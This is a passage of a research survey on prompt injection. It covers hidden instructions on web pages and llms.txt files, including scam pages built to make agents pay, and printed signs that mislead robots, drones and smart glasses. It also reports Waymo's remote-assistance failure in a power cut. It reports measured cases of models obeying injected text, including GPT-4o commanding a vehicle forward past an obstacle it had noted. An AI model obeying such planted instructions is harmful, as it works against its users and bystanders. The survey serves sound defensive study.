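In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 archive of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. That half held 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They used software to search for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 27,860 matches. More than half were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles that quoted an injection. Two reviewers sorted the matches, handling near-identical ones in groups,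 and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

About eight pages per million contained hidden instructions. An agent that opened 1,000 random pages a day would encounter one roughly every four months, but real agents don't browse at random. The rate was lower on the 10,000 most popular sites, though job listings and shopping sites raised it even in some of the higher ranks, and people send agents to these sites to do things for them.

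The true number is certainly higher, because the search could not find injections in unfamiliar wording, in most languages other than English, in images, or behind a login.

Most of the injections were copies, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of them. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection then. The team started from pages that still had an injection in October 2025 and would have missed any that owners had already deleted, so this figure doesn't show that injections usually last a year.

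To collect more examples, the team also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. This raised the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. Because the team searched them only for servers with suspicious phrases, the larger set is useful for studying what injections look like but not for estimating how common they are.

### Where they are on the page

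About 70% of the 15,387 injections were in places that browsers never display. Response headers contained 7,887, structured data 1,996, code comments 675, and page metadata 221. Most of those in structured data were in JSON-LD, where they would break Google's rule against marking up anything that visitors cannot see.

The other 4,608 injections were in parts of the page that a browser could display. When the team loaded those pages in January 2026, styling hid 2,703 of the injections, for example by matching the text colour to the background. Visitors could see only 236. The rest had disappeared or were on pages that no longer loaded.

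### Who writes them, and why

Site operators wrote 81% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample. Another 18% came from people whose material a site publishes, such as employers who post job advertisements, and 2% came from users' comments. The operators' share is high partly because an operator can add one sentence to a template and have it appear on thousands of pages. Users' comments make up a larger share when counted by host, as they were the source on 81 of the 285 hosts. An agent's developer therefore cannot assume that a site with an honest owner is free of injections.

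Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 injections by apparent aim. One injection can have several aims, so the counts for each aim add up to more than the total.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make it reveal that it is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
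| Replace its task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, a source or a job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The hidden instructions were aimed mainly at scrapers. Far fewer were aimed at agents that answer customers or screen job applicants, but those agents may have access to private records, so a single successful attack could do more harm.

### Whether a defensive injection is an attack

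The paper calls injections defensive when they protect content or expose bots. In one example, a job advertisement tells AI assistants to begin their applications with a specific phrase so that the employer can recognise automated ones. Site owners have some reason to try this, because compliance with robots.txt is voluntary and the paper cites research showing that AI agents do not follow it consistently.

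It is hard to tell from the text alone whether the writer of a hidden instruction meant to protect data or disrupt a model. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, tells the model to return random numbers. The paper classes demands for nonsense as offensive, yet one of its examples of data protection includes the same demand, followed by terms about AI training. The writer of either version may simply have been annoyed by scrapers.

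Under the definition used here, a defensive injection is still an injection, because it works only if the system obeys it as if it came from the user. Whether it is also an attack is better judged by who it would harm than by the page owner's motive. A notice that forbids training on a page does no harm to a user who wants a summary of it, but a demand for nonsense spoils the summary for a user who had every right to read the page. The sample also includes 157 injections with commands of the kind that delete files or databases. If an agent ran one on its user's computer, the owner's dislike of scrapers would not justify the damage.

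Site owners can reply that they never agreed to serve machines and have no obligation to make their pages useful to bots. That justifies blocking bots, but hidden instructions are a poor substitute because they can affect both a company copying the whole site and an assistant reading one page to a blind user. They also work best on weak models, so a company with a well-defended scraper may be affected least. Khodayari and colleagues argue for machine-readable access rules that sites could enforce.

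Some instructions to AI systems protect the reader. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), an article by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes many real injections. It opens with a visible instruction for AI agents to treat the injections as educational and not follow them. Google searched Common Crawl and found site owners who asked AI systems to add relevant context to their summaries. It classed these requests as benign. It also found a page that lures agents to a second page that never finishes loading.

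### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, from one with under a billion parameters to GPT-5.4. Each model had to summarise the page containing each injection in four forms: plain text without code, HTML, the raw response with HTML and headers, and a snapshot describing the page as a browser had rendered it. This made 5,200 runs.

| Form of the page | Runs in which the model obeyed | Runs that failed |
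|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Many of the HTML pages and raw responses were too long for the model to summarize, so it could not obey any injections in them. Excluding these failed runs raises the rates only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses, so failures explain little of the gap. The snapshots also suggest this, because they rarely failed, yet models obeyed the injections in them no more often than those in the HTML.

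The team's explanation is that a model given the HTML can tell that a sentence is in a comment or has a text size of zero, and may infer that visitors weren't supposed to read it. Converting the page to plain text, as in Saxton's test, removes those clues. It also discards the headers, so some of the 100 injections probably never reached the models in that form, and the rate for those that did may have been higher than 3.9%. Developers still have a practical reason to prefer plain text, which is much shorter and so more likely to fit within a model's input limit.

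Models with up to 8 billion parameters followed the injected instruction in 8% of their plain-text runs, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The closed models pointed out the injection in 25% of runs and the small models in 5%. In six runs, a model warned about the instruction and then followed it.

In all these runs, the model had to write a summary and had no tools, so the results don't show how often an agent would take a harmful action. Most of the injections were also cruder than the automated attacks that produced the far higher rates in Anthropic's coding tests.

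The user's wording can matter more than the attacker's in determining whether a model follows hidden instructions. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a study from the security company Signals Corps, tested three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by putting test instructions in the response headers they encountered. The models ignored these instructions by default, but complied in seven of nine further runs in which the user asked them to do whatever the site directed.

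### What llms.txt files contain

Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 llms.txt files, which seem an obvious place for injections because they exist for language models to read. Ten files matched its strictest test for injections. Staff read all ten and found that six were false alarms, including technical documentation that explained how language models mark the start of a message.

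Four of the hidden instructions were genuine. One was a security researcher's clearly labelled test, and another was a joke about poisoning crawler logs. The other two asked the model to play a character, and one also told it to fetch a second file. Common Crawl concluded that technically skilled people had written all four to make a point. In a separate study, Andrews's company found two attempts in the llms.txt files of 113,457 sites.

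Promotion and mild steering were more common. In Common Crawl's sample, 102 files contained instructions for models to favour the owner's products or not mention competitors, and 3,793 had suggestions about which pages to concentrate on. A few vendors' tools generate most llms.txt files, so many owners have probably never considered what is in theirs.

Errors are a bigger problem in these llms.txt files than malicious content. Thirty-two of them listed Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, as unwelcome. In August 2026, Common Crawl staff compared them with each site's robots.txt, the file that crawlers obey. None of the 31 sites they could check blocked CCBot. One llms.txt file had a section dated June 2026 that listed CCBot as blocked, although the site's robots.txt allowed it. Owners who thought they had opted out had not, and an agent that relied on the llms.txt file would have reported the wrong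 policy.

Errors of this kind can also make an agent run a stranger's code. Coding agents often install packages, which are pieces of software that anyone can publish under an unused name. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* (2026) reports that researchers found llms.txt files on 120 domains that referred to package names nobody had claimed. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026), the researchers registered a handful of these names and published packages that contacted their server when run. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server, and a few dozen more responses followed from other large companies and startups. The records showed that coding agents, including Claude, Codex and Hermes, had started installations.

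This happened without any hidden instructions because the agents trusted documentation that named packages the documentation's owner did not control. A criminal could have registered the same package names.

Few llms.txt files can mislead anyone, because few are requested. *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) used server records from customers of Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools. About 38,000 of the 137,210 domains had the file, and 97% of those files received no requests in May 2026. The study covered only that month, though other reports have described the files as "never requested". The other 1,100 or so files received about 22,000 requests, 19.5% of them from named AI tools. Anthropic's coding agent, which can install software, fetched the files more often than any AI search or assistant bot did.

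### Pages built to take money

In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve it. Unit 42 believes this was the first known case of its kind, and knows of no confirmed success against a working ad checker. Unit 42 also found pages with instructions meant to make AI agents buy running shoes, subscribe to a paid plan, make a donation, or send $5,000 to a private account.

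Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes two campaigns in more detail. One used a site disguised as documentation for a software library, which the attacker filled with search terms so that an agent looking for help with the library would probably find it. The site's structured data and hidden text both claimed that a $3 licence would fix an error, and the structured data included a payment link. Zscaler suggests that agents may give structured data more weight than ordinary page text, but notes that this varies between agents.

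Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments with no spending limit. It ran the agent on the site with 26 models, using no real money. Four models paid: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Llama.

The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its structured data named DeBank's real web address as the publisher. When the agent also had the real DeBank site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source.

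Zscaler overstates these results when it calls them "measurable real-world impact", because it tested its own agent with simulated payments. The attacker's cryptocurrency account had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and Zscaler suggests that the money may have come from earlier schemes. The library site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a matching payment could have come from a person. None of these reports documents a real user who lost money through an agent.

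The running-shoe site in Unit 42's article also appears in Zscaler's list of sites connected to the false documentation, so counting the two reports separately would count one attacker's work twice.

Google found few attempts to steal data, and those it found were unsophisticated. It attributed most of the malicious-looking text to individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) compares this work with a study by the security company Forcepoint. Neither study found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint took the reuse of templates across sites as a sign of organised tools. Reuse alone is weak evidence of that, since people also copy jokes and anti-scraping notices from one another. The ten linked code repositories that Zscaler traced to one attacker are better evidence.

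### Why the counts differ

The studies searched different material and counted different things, so their totals cannot be added together or used to plot a trend.

| Study | What it searched | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion addresses, October 2025 | 12,075 injections of any kind on 285 hosts |
| Google | Several Common Crawl archives, up to February 2026 | No total; a 32% rise in the malicious category over three months |
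| Unit 42 | Data from its own security products | No total; 28.6% sought irrelevant output and 14.2% sought to destroy data |
| Zscaler | Malicious sites it was investigating | Two campaigns |
| Andrews | Headers of 217 million responses, September 2026 | Injection attempts from 30 sites |
| Common Crawl | 584,107 llms.txt files, July 2026 | Four genuine injections |

The results of the two studies that examined headers seem to differ the most. Khodayari and colleagues found 7,887 injections in headers on about 1,640 hosts, while Andrews found only 30 sites with any. Much of the larger number came from targeted searches of Censys and Shodan. A single template appeared on 1,018 hosts, most of which must have come from those searches, because the Common Crawl sample had only 285 hosts with injections of any kind. Khodayari's team also counted every header match as genuine without reviewing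 it. Andrews examined a tenth of a later crawl and separated orders from other messages to AI systems. Of the 7,959 sites whose headers contained messages to AI systems, 7,271 only pointed to a resource such as an llms.txt file.

How hidden the injections appear also depends on where researchers look. In Unit 42's data, 38% of injections were in plain view, compared with fewer than 2% in Khodayari's. Andrews points out that none of the ten delivery methods in Unit 42's data involves headers, where Khodayari's team found half of its cases.

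Severity ratings also differ because Unit 42 and Google assess different things, so they can both be right about the same page. Unit 42 rates a command to delete a database as critical because of the damage it would do if an agent obeyed. Google considers a similar command unlikely to succeed and about as sophisticated as the pranks.

The 32% rise Google reported is the only measurement here of change over time. The figures are comparable because Google repeated the same search on successive archives. But Google gave no starting number, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

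### Pages that only agents receive

A server can show a person and an AI agent different pages at the same address, a practice called cloaking. Browsers and bots usually send identifying information when they request a page, and the server can use it to choose which version to return.

Serving AI visitors different content can be useful. Linehan describes a consultant who gives them a short summary of his test sites, with directions for requesting more. But a malicious owner could show ordinary pages to people and crawlers and serve the injection only to agents. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that Common Crawl would not capture such pages, so their count leaves out the injections whose authors took the most care to avoid detection.

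When the team reloaded its pages in January 2026, it could not find 1,583 of the injections. The owners might have removed them, or the servers might have detected an automated browser and sent different content. The researchers reopened pages by hand in an ordinary browser window, which can reveal injections that servers hide from bots but not those they show only to a particular company's agent.

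Some servers already check whether a visitor is an AI bot. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded the result of this check, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as an AI bot. This shows that such classification is routine, but not that those sites sent the crawler different content. None of the studies measured how many sites change the page after classifying a visitor.

Because a website can send AI agents a different page from the one it sends browsers, the way researchers identify their requests affects what they find. The technical blog rud.is (2026) checked 100 cybersecurity companies for llms.txt files using requests identified as coming from a browser, so it would have missed any version sent only to AI agents. Similarly, an employee who opens the address an agent visited to find out why it behaved strangely may see an ordinary page. Andrews recommends that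 companies check the sites they depend on by requesting pages the way their agents do.

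## Written signs that robots take as instructions

A few ordinary words on a sheet of paper can mislead a robot that uses a vision-language model. This is called physical prompt injection, a form of indirect prompt injection that uses written words in a camera's view, and it works for the same reason as on web agents. Researchers have demonstrated it in photographs, in simulators and on small vehicles, mostly with models that are now old. On public roads, robotaxis have instead failed by ignoring genuine signs and police officers.

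### Reading correctly and obeying wrongly

Physical prompt injection differs from an adversarial patch, which makes the model misread what it sees. The model reads the injected words correctly, as a passer-by could, but treats them as instructions even though they have no authority over it. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots, describes the error as promoting information in the scene "from descriptive evidence to control authority".

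The two attacks therefore need different defences, and a model that reads better may even be easier to instruct. The survey argues that a robot has to determine what a piece of text is allowed to change as well as what it means. For example, a notice might be allowed to change the robot's route but not its safety rules. Filtering out malicious-looking text doesn't solve the problem, because an attack can use ordinary words.

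A false speed-limit sign also works when the car reads it correctly, but an attacker can do less with it than with a sign aimed at a vision-language model, which can respond to any sentence. An ordinary sign reader responds only to a fixed list of signs, so a false stop sign can only make the car stop.

### Tests on drones and a small vehicle

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who could show a sign to a robot's camera but could not touch the robot or its software. A program searched for wording and colours that worked across many images of a scene. The team tested the resulting signs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and on InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with downloadable weights.

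There were three main tasks. In one, a drone making an emergency landing had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. In another, the model answered questions from DriveLM, a research driving system, about six camera views and then about what the car should do, for instance when pedestrians were crossing in front of it. In the third, a drone searched for a missing police car and had to reject other cars.

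The paper's headline success rates are up to 95.5% for tracking the car, 81.8% for driving and 72.8% for landing, although the highest tracking figure in its main results is 92.5%. The table shows how well the signs worked on images the search program had not used, and how often each model gave the attacker's preferred answer without a sign. The last row comes from a test with a small robotic vehicle.

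| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking a car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Landing a drone | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Small robotic vehicle | 4.3% | 87.8–92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1–54.3% |

InternVL often chose wrongly even without a sign. In the driving task, the sign raised its rate of wrong choices by only 18 percentage points, so most of the wrong choices counted as successful attacks may have been ordinary errors. GPT-4o rarely made these errors without a sign, so the signs caused nearly all of its wrong answers. Burbano and colleagues think the signs carried over to new images better with GPT-4o because that model is better at reading text.

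In the test with the small vehicle, another robot blocked the way and the right command was to stop. With a printed sign in view, GPT-4o generated a command to go on in at least 87% of trials. The trials used photographs of the scene in different light and positions, so the percentages measure commands, not collisions. One of GPT-4o's explanations identified the sign and the risk of a crash, but recommended moving forward because the sign suggested it was safe. If that explanation reflects how the model reached its decision, the sign outweighed a danger the model had recognised.

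The team also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, where the drone's height and angle and the lighting kept changing. The drone always landed on the safer roof when there was no sign, but went to the hazardous roof in 92% of runs with one.

The signs' effect depends partly on their appearance, not only on the model reading them correctly. In the landing task, signs with plain lettering misled GPT-4o 25.5% of the time, compared with 72.8% after the program had also tuned their appearance. A person could read both kinds, so the distinction between a written instruction and an adversarial patch is less clear in practice than in the definitions.

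All of these were research systems built on off-the-shelf, general-purpose models. The team did not test a commercial car or a model trained specifically for driving. Lidar would usually give a robotaxi a separate basis for stopping for an obstacle, regardless of how a language model interpreted a sign.

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, prepared signs without knowing what the user would ask. In tests on a ground vehicle with a camera, the signs succeeded 80% to 98% of the time against six older models. The team counted a success whenever a chosen word appeared in the answer, so an answer that quoted the sign to reject it could also count. The signs had to be easy to read. In one simulated city, the success rate against GPT-4o fell from 92% to 8% when the text shrank to about a quarter of its original size. An attacker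 therefore needs either a robot that comes close or a large sign, which people nearby are more likely to notice.

### Notes on a sorting table

A program generated the signs in *CHAI* after trial runs on the models. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested plain, untuned printed notes.

In one study, a model received an overhead photograph of a robot's workspace and a command to put a fruit in its basket. The workspace contained plastic fruit and vegetables and three baskets: blue for fruit, green for vegetables and red for everything else. The model replied with an item, a basket and a list of steps. The robot arm never moved, so the study measured only planning.

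The team wrote 20 misleading notes and one harmless greeting. It tested every combination of these 21 notes, three arrangements of the table, three versions of the command and three models ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials. The misleading notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The greeting never caused the error. The developers of all three models have since released newer ones, so these rates are weak evidence about the robots that companies might build today.

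The averages also depend heavily on which notes the team chose to write. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes that claimed some authority, such as a system message or a safety notice, worked in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and 63% to 80% with Gemini, depending on the command, but in no more than about 13% with Qwen. The results are less certain than the number of trials suggests, because the team used a setting that makes a model's answers nearly repeatable, so repeating each combination ten times added little. Each model's rate is based on 180 different combinations of note, command and table.

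All three models did worst with the most detailed command, which included the full sorting rule. Notes containing a different rule never worked against the two shorter commands, but they worked against the full rule in 38% of trials with Gemini and 20% with GPT-4o. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that including a rule in the command gives a note something to overwrite. Another possible reason is that the shorter commands specified the basket for the fruit, while the longer one required the model to work it out from the rule.

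### Why noticing a note is not enough

Each model also gave a short explanation of its plan, and the researchers used software to check whether the explanation mentioned the note. It did in 99.9% of successful attacks, which suggests that an attack almost never worked unless the model noticed the note. However, models often mentioned a note and still followed the original command.

An attack's success rate is therefore roughly the probability that the model mentions the note, multiplied by the probability that it obeys a note it has mentioned:

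| Model | Mentioned the note | Obeyed it once mentioned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

The attacks succeed at similar rates against GPT-4o and Gemini for different reasons. Gemini mentioned more notes but followed a smaller share of them. Much of GPT-4o's resistance came from overlooking notes, which is poor protection. If its successor read every note and followed the same share, the rate could approach 77%, assuming the notes GPT-4o overlooked were as persuasive as the others.

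The 99.9% figure probably overstates the link between noticing the note and choosing the wrong basket, because mentioning a note is an imperfect measure of noticing it. The required format put the explanation after the choice, so a model that chose the wrong basket may have mentioned the note to explain why. A model that chose correctly could have read the note without mentioning it.

### What it costs to ignore writing

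Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences. The first added an instruction to ignore any commands written in the scene. The second called the same model again to check whether the plan followed the original command. The third used text-recognition software to find and cover writing in the photograph before the model received it.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
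| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore written commands | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering all writing | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Covering the writing stopped every attack, and none of the defences made the robot worse at sorting fruit, a task that doesn't require reading. But the authors acknowledge that a robot that masks all writing cannot read a warehouse shelf number, a food package or a medicine label. The other two defences leave labels readable, but they tell the model to put the operator's instructions ahead of written ones. If a colleague had put a genuine notice on a contaminated basket, a robot that followed either defence strictly would use the basket anyway. The team also did not test notes designed to get past the defences.

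Masking has an especially serious drawback for smart glasses, since people may wear them to have signs read to them. For *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put printed notes in real indoor scenes and took more than 200 photographs with Meta's smart glasses. They gave the photographs to 12 models rather than to the assistant that Meta supplies with the glasses. The paper reports success rates of up to 96% in simulated tests and 60% in real scenes.

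The models differed widely in how often they followed the notes. In bright photographs taken within two metres, Qwen3-VL-235B followed them every time in three of the six tasks, including giving directions and judging whether the way ahead was safe. Claude Haiku's highest rate in any task was 23%. Larger models were generally more vulnerable. Distance affected the rates more than light or viewing angle did, and Qwen3-VL-235B's rate across the tasks fell from 67% at one metre to 29% at 2.5 metres.

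A sighted wearer can see a staircase that the glasses fail to mention, but a blind wearer may not be able to check. Even sighted wearers can miss the cause of a wrong answer. The team found that models could follow notes in a language the wearer did not know, so the person at risk may be unable to read a note that other people can.

Li and colleagues tried to mask only dangerous text. Their software finds each piece of text, asks a separate language model how likely it is to be a malicious instruction, and blurs it if the score is high. In the three tasks where Qwen3-VL-235B had always failed, this cut the attack success rate to between 12% and 15%. They call the defence a prototype and warn that aggressive masking could remove useful information. The defence also depends on whether a model can recognise a malicious instruction from its wording.

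### When the same words can be right or wrong

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) show in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* that a robot cannot tell from a sign's wording alone whether to follow it. A sign that says to turn right may steer a car around a roadblock, direct other drivers to a car park, or send the car off a cliff. The team calls the difficulty of telling these cases apart *trust boundary confusion*, and tested models on both helpful and misleading texts.

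In a picture-editing test, GPT-4o followed 56% of the helpful instructions written in the pictures, such as copyright warnings, and 8% of the misleading ones. A filter that removed every embedded instruction reduced both figures to zero, so it would have looked perfect in a test that included only misleading instructions.

The team's own defence uses three calls to a model. The first lists all the writing in the image, the second judges whether each text is helpful or misleading, and the third makes the plan. With this defence, GPT-4o followed 99% of the helpful texts and 1% of the misleading ones. The judging step was essential. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had only the list of texts, the share of misleading ones it followed rose from 5.5% to 36%, which fits the finding that a model has to detect a text before it can follow it. Three calls also take longer than one, and the delay matters in driving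 because a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres every second.

The texts in this test were easier to judge than many real signs. Most of the helpful ones were prohibitions and most of the misleading ones set a new task, so a model could do well by obeying prohibitions and ignoring everything else. An attacker could write a false prohibition, and some legitimate signs set a new task.

### A worker with a handwritten detour sign

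Suppose a burst pipe has closed a street. A construction worker stands in front of the hole with a handwritten cardboard sign that says to take the next left. An automated car arrives with a passenger who has asked to go straight on.

The car should obey the road worker's sign, even though the case looks just like physical prompt injection. In both, a stranger puts words in the camera's view that override the user's request. A prankster's sign could look identical to the worker's, but it is an injection because the prankster has no right to direct traffic. The definition therefore has to depend on the writer's authority, which a camera cannot see directly.

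The simple defences fail here. A car that masks writing would miss the detour, and a second check would reject the new route because the passenger had not asked for it. Burbano and colleagues point out that authenticating instructions works where trusted sources are known in advance, as in a household, but not on public streets or in disaster zones. They conclude that a robot must judge whether an instruction suits its surroundings and task.

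Cones, a digger, a high-visibility vest and other cars turning left are some evidence that the worker is genuine. But a prankster can buy a vest, so the car also has to compare the harms of being wrong either way, as with the conflicting speed limits earlier. If *p* is the probability that the worker is genuine, *G* the harm from ignoring a genuine worker and *O* the harm from obeying a false one, the car should obey when *p* is greater than *O*/(*O* + *G*). If driving into the roadworks would be 20 times as harmful as a needless detour, the threshold is 1/21, so the car should turn left even if it is only 5% sure the worker is genuine.

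How confident a car should be that a sign is genuine before obeying it depends on the instruction. Workers sometimes direct traffic into the oncoming lane, where obeying a false sign could be as harmful as ignoring a real one. In that case, the car should obey only if the sign is more than 50% likely to be genuine, and it should also look for evidence that someone has stopped the oncoming traffic. The car should refuse an instruction to unlock its doors or drive at pedestrians, however genuine the worker appears, because the authority to direct traffic does not cover either.

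Stopping and waiting is not always safe. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects incidents in which automated vehicles stopped and caused a different danger. In one, a vehicle reportedly blocked an ambulance crew on its way to a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas. The paper calls for driving systems to estimate both what a person directing traffic means and whether that person is a legitimate source of instructions. It cites a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, but under controlled conditions and with a limited set of gestures. General models may do much worse. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (2025) found that, without special training, they failed to understand what people's gestures meant for traffic.

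Some commercial robotaxis have failed to follow genuine instructions. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes vehicles that drove past signs saying a ramp was closed. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026, after some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes one that tried to pass a police car holding back freeway traffic.

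None of these reports involves an attacker or shows how a Waymo would respond to a false sign. They do show that a company can't make its cars safe just by making them less responsive to strangers. The software update for the November recall has to make the cars more responsive to people who direct traffic by hand, and Hogan asks what such a car would do if the person waving it through a red light were not a police officer.

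## Single points of failure

A single point of failure can fail without an attacker, for example because of a substation fire or a mistake in a template, and the harm depends on how many systems rely on it. An attack surface matters only if somebody attacks it, though one component can raise both concerns. An attacker could put a false lane on a map company's server, but the server could also crash, which better passwords would not prevent.

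### Why two checks can fail together

Engineers usually guard against a failure by adding a second component that does the same job. If each component fails once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses.

One event can often disable both a check and its backup, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Low sun, for example, can dazzle two cameras that face the same way. If each check fails with probability *p*, and a share *β* of its failures come from a cause that affects both, then the probability that both fail is about *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)². With *p* at 1 in 1,000 and *β* at 5%, both checks fail about 51 times per million uses, 50 from the shared cause and 0.9 from coincidence.

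| Share of failures with a common cause | Joint failures per million uses | Improvement over one check |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1,000-fold |
| 1% | 11 | 91-fold |
| 5% | 51 | 20-fold |
| 20% | 201 | 5-fold |

A third check with the same weakness would not prevent any of the 50 shared failures. A check with a different weakness would help more, even if it were less reliable on its own. But engineers rarely know *β* in advance, because testing each component separately doesn't reveal it and the events that do may be years apart.

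### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes, however, a car requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for an answer before it goes.

In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed, leaving some cars stopped at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

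The company counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both reported this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The Voice of San Francisco explained that just over 800 cars had entered the area, so some stopped more than once. The count also includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

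Even a few stopped cars can do harm in the wrong place. According to SFCTA, at least three hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

### How the requests piled up

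KQED reported in March 2026 that Waymo had about 70 remote workers for roughly 3,000 vehicles across the country. One worker can serve more than 40 cars because few cars normally need help at the same time. During the power cut, many cars needed help at once and for the same reason.

A queue can suddenly become unmanageable when requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a team can answer 100 requests a minute. At 90 a minute, most cars wait only briefly. At 120, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes six minutes to reach a worker. A fleet could therefore cope all afternoon and then be stuck waiting for help in the evening.

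Stopped cars also obstructed one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that clearing such a jam may mean freeing certain cars first, which is difficult if remote workers treat each car as a separate case.

The power cut weakened other safeguards too. It knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and robotaxis need a network to reach remote workers. Waymo's own facilities also lost power, so the company began calling cars back at about 3 p.m. In its filing, Waymo attributes the slow answers to the volume of requests and does not mention the phone network, so outsiders cannot tell how much the network contributed.

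Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timing supports his view, since Waymo had hours of warning before the queue grew. A company representative told the city's hearing that Waymo delayed pausing service because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the power company's estimates for restoring power were too optimistic. The design also contributed. Waiting for permission is cautious behaviour in one car, and Waymo had adopted the rule when its fleet was smaller.

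Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and announced an update to give every car information about power cuts. By the end of January, Waymo had added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Staff could also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there would ask for confirmation less often. This marking is a new shared input, so if staff drew the region wrongly, every car inside it would have the wrong information.

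Waymo also said it had improved its staffing for emergencies, but at the March hearing it gave no numbers and would not commit to connecting its software to the city's warnings to avoid an area. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to set rules for remote assistance. One such rule is a California law that requires operators, from 1 July 2026, to run a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds.

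### Other robotaxi stoppages in 2026

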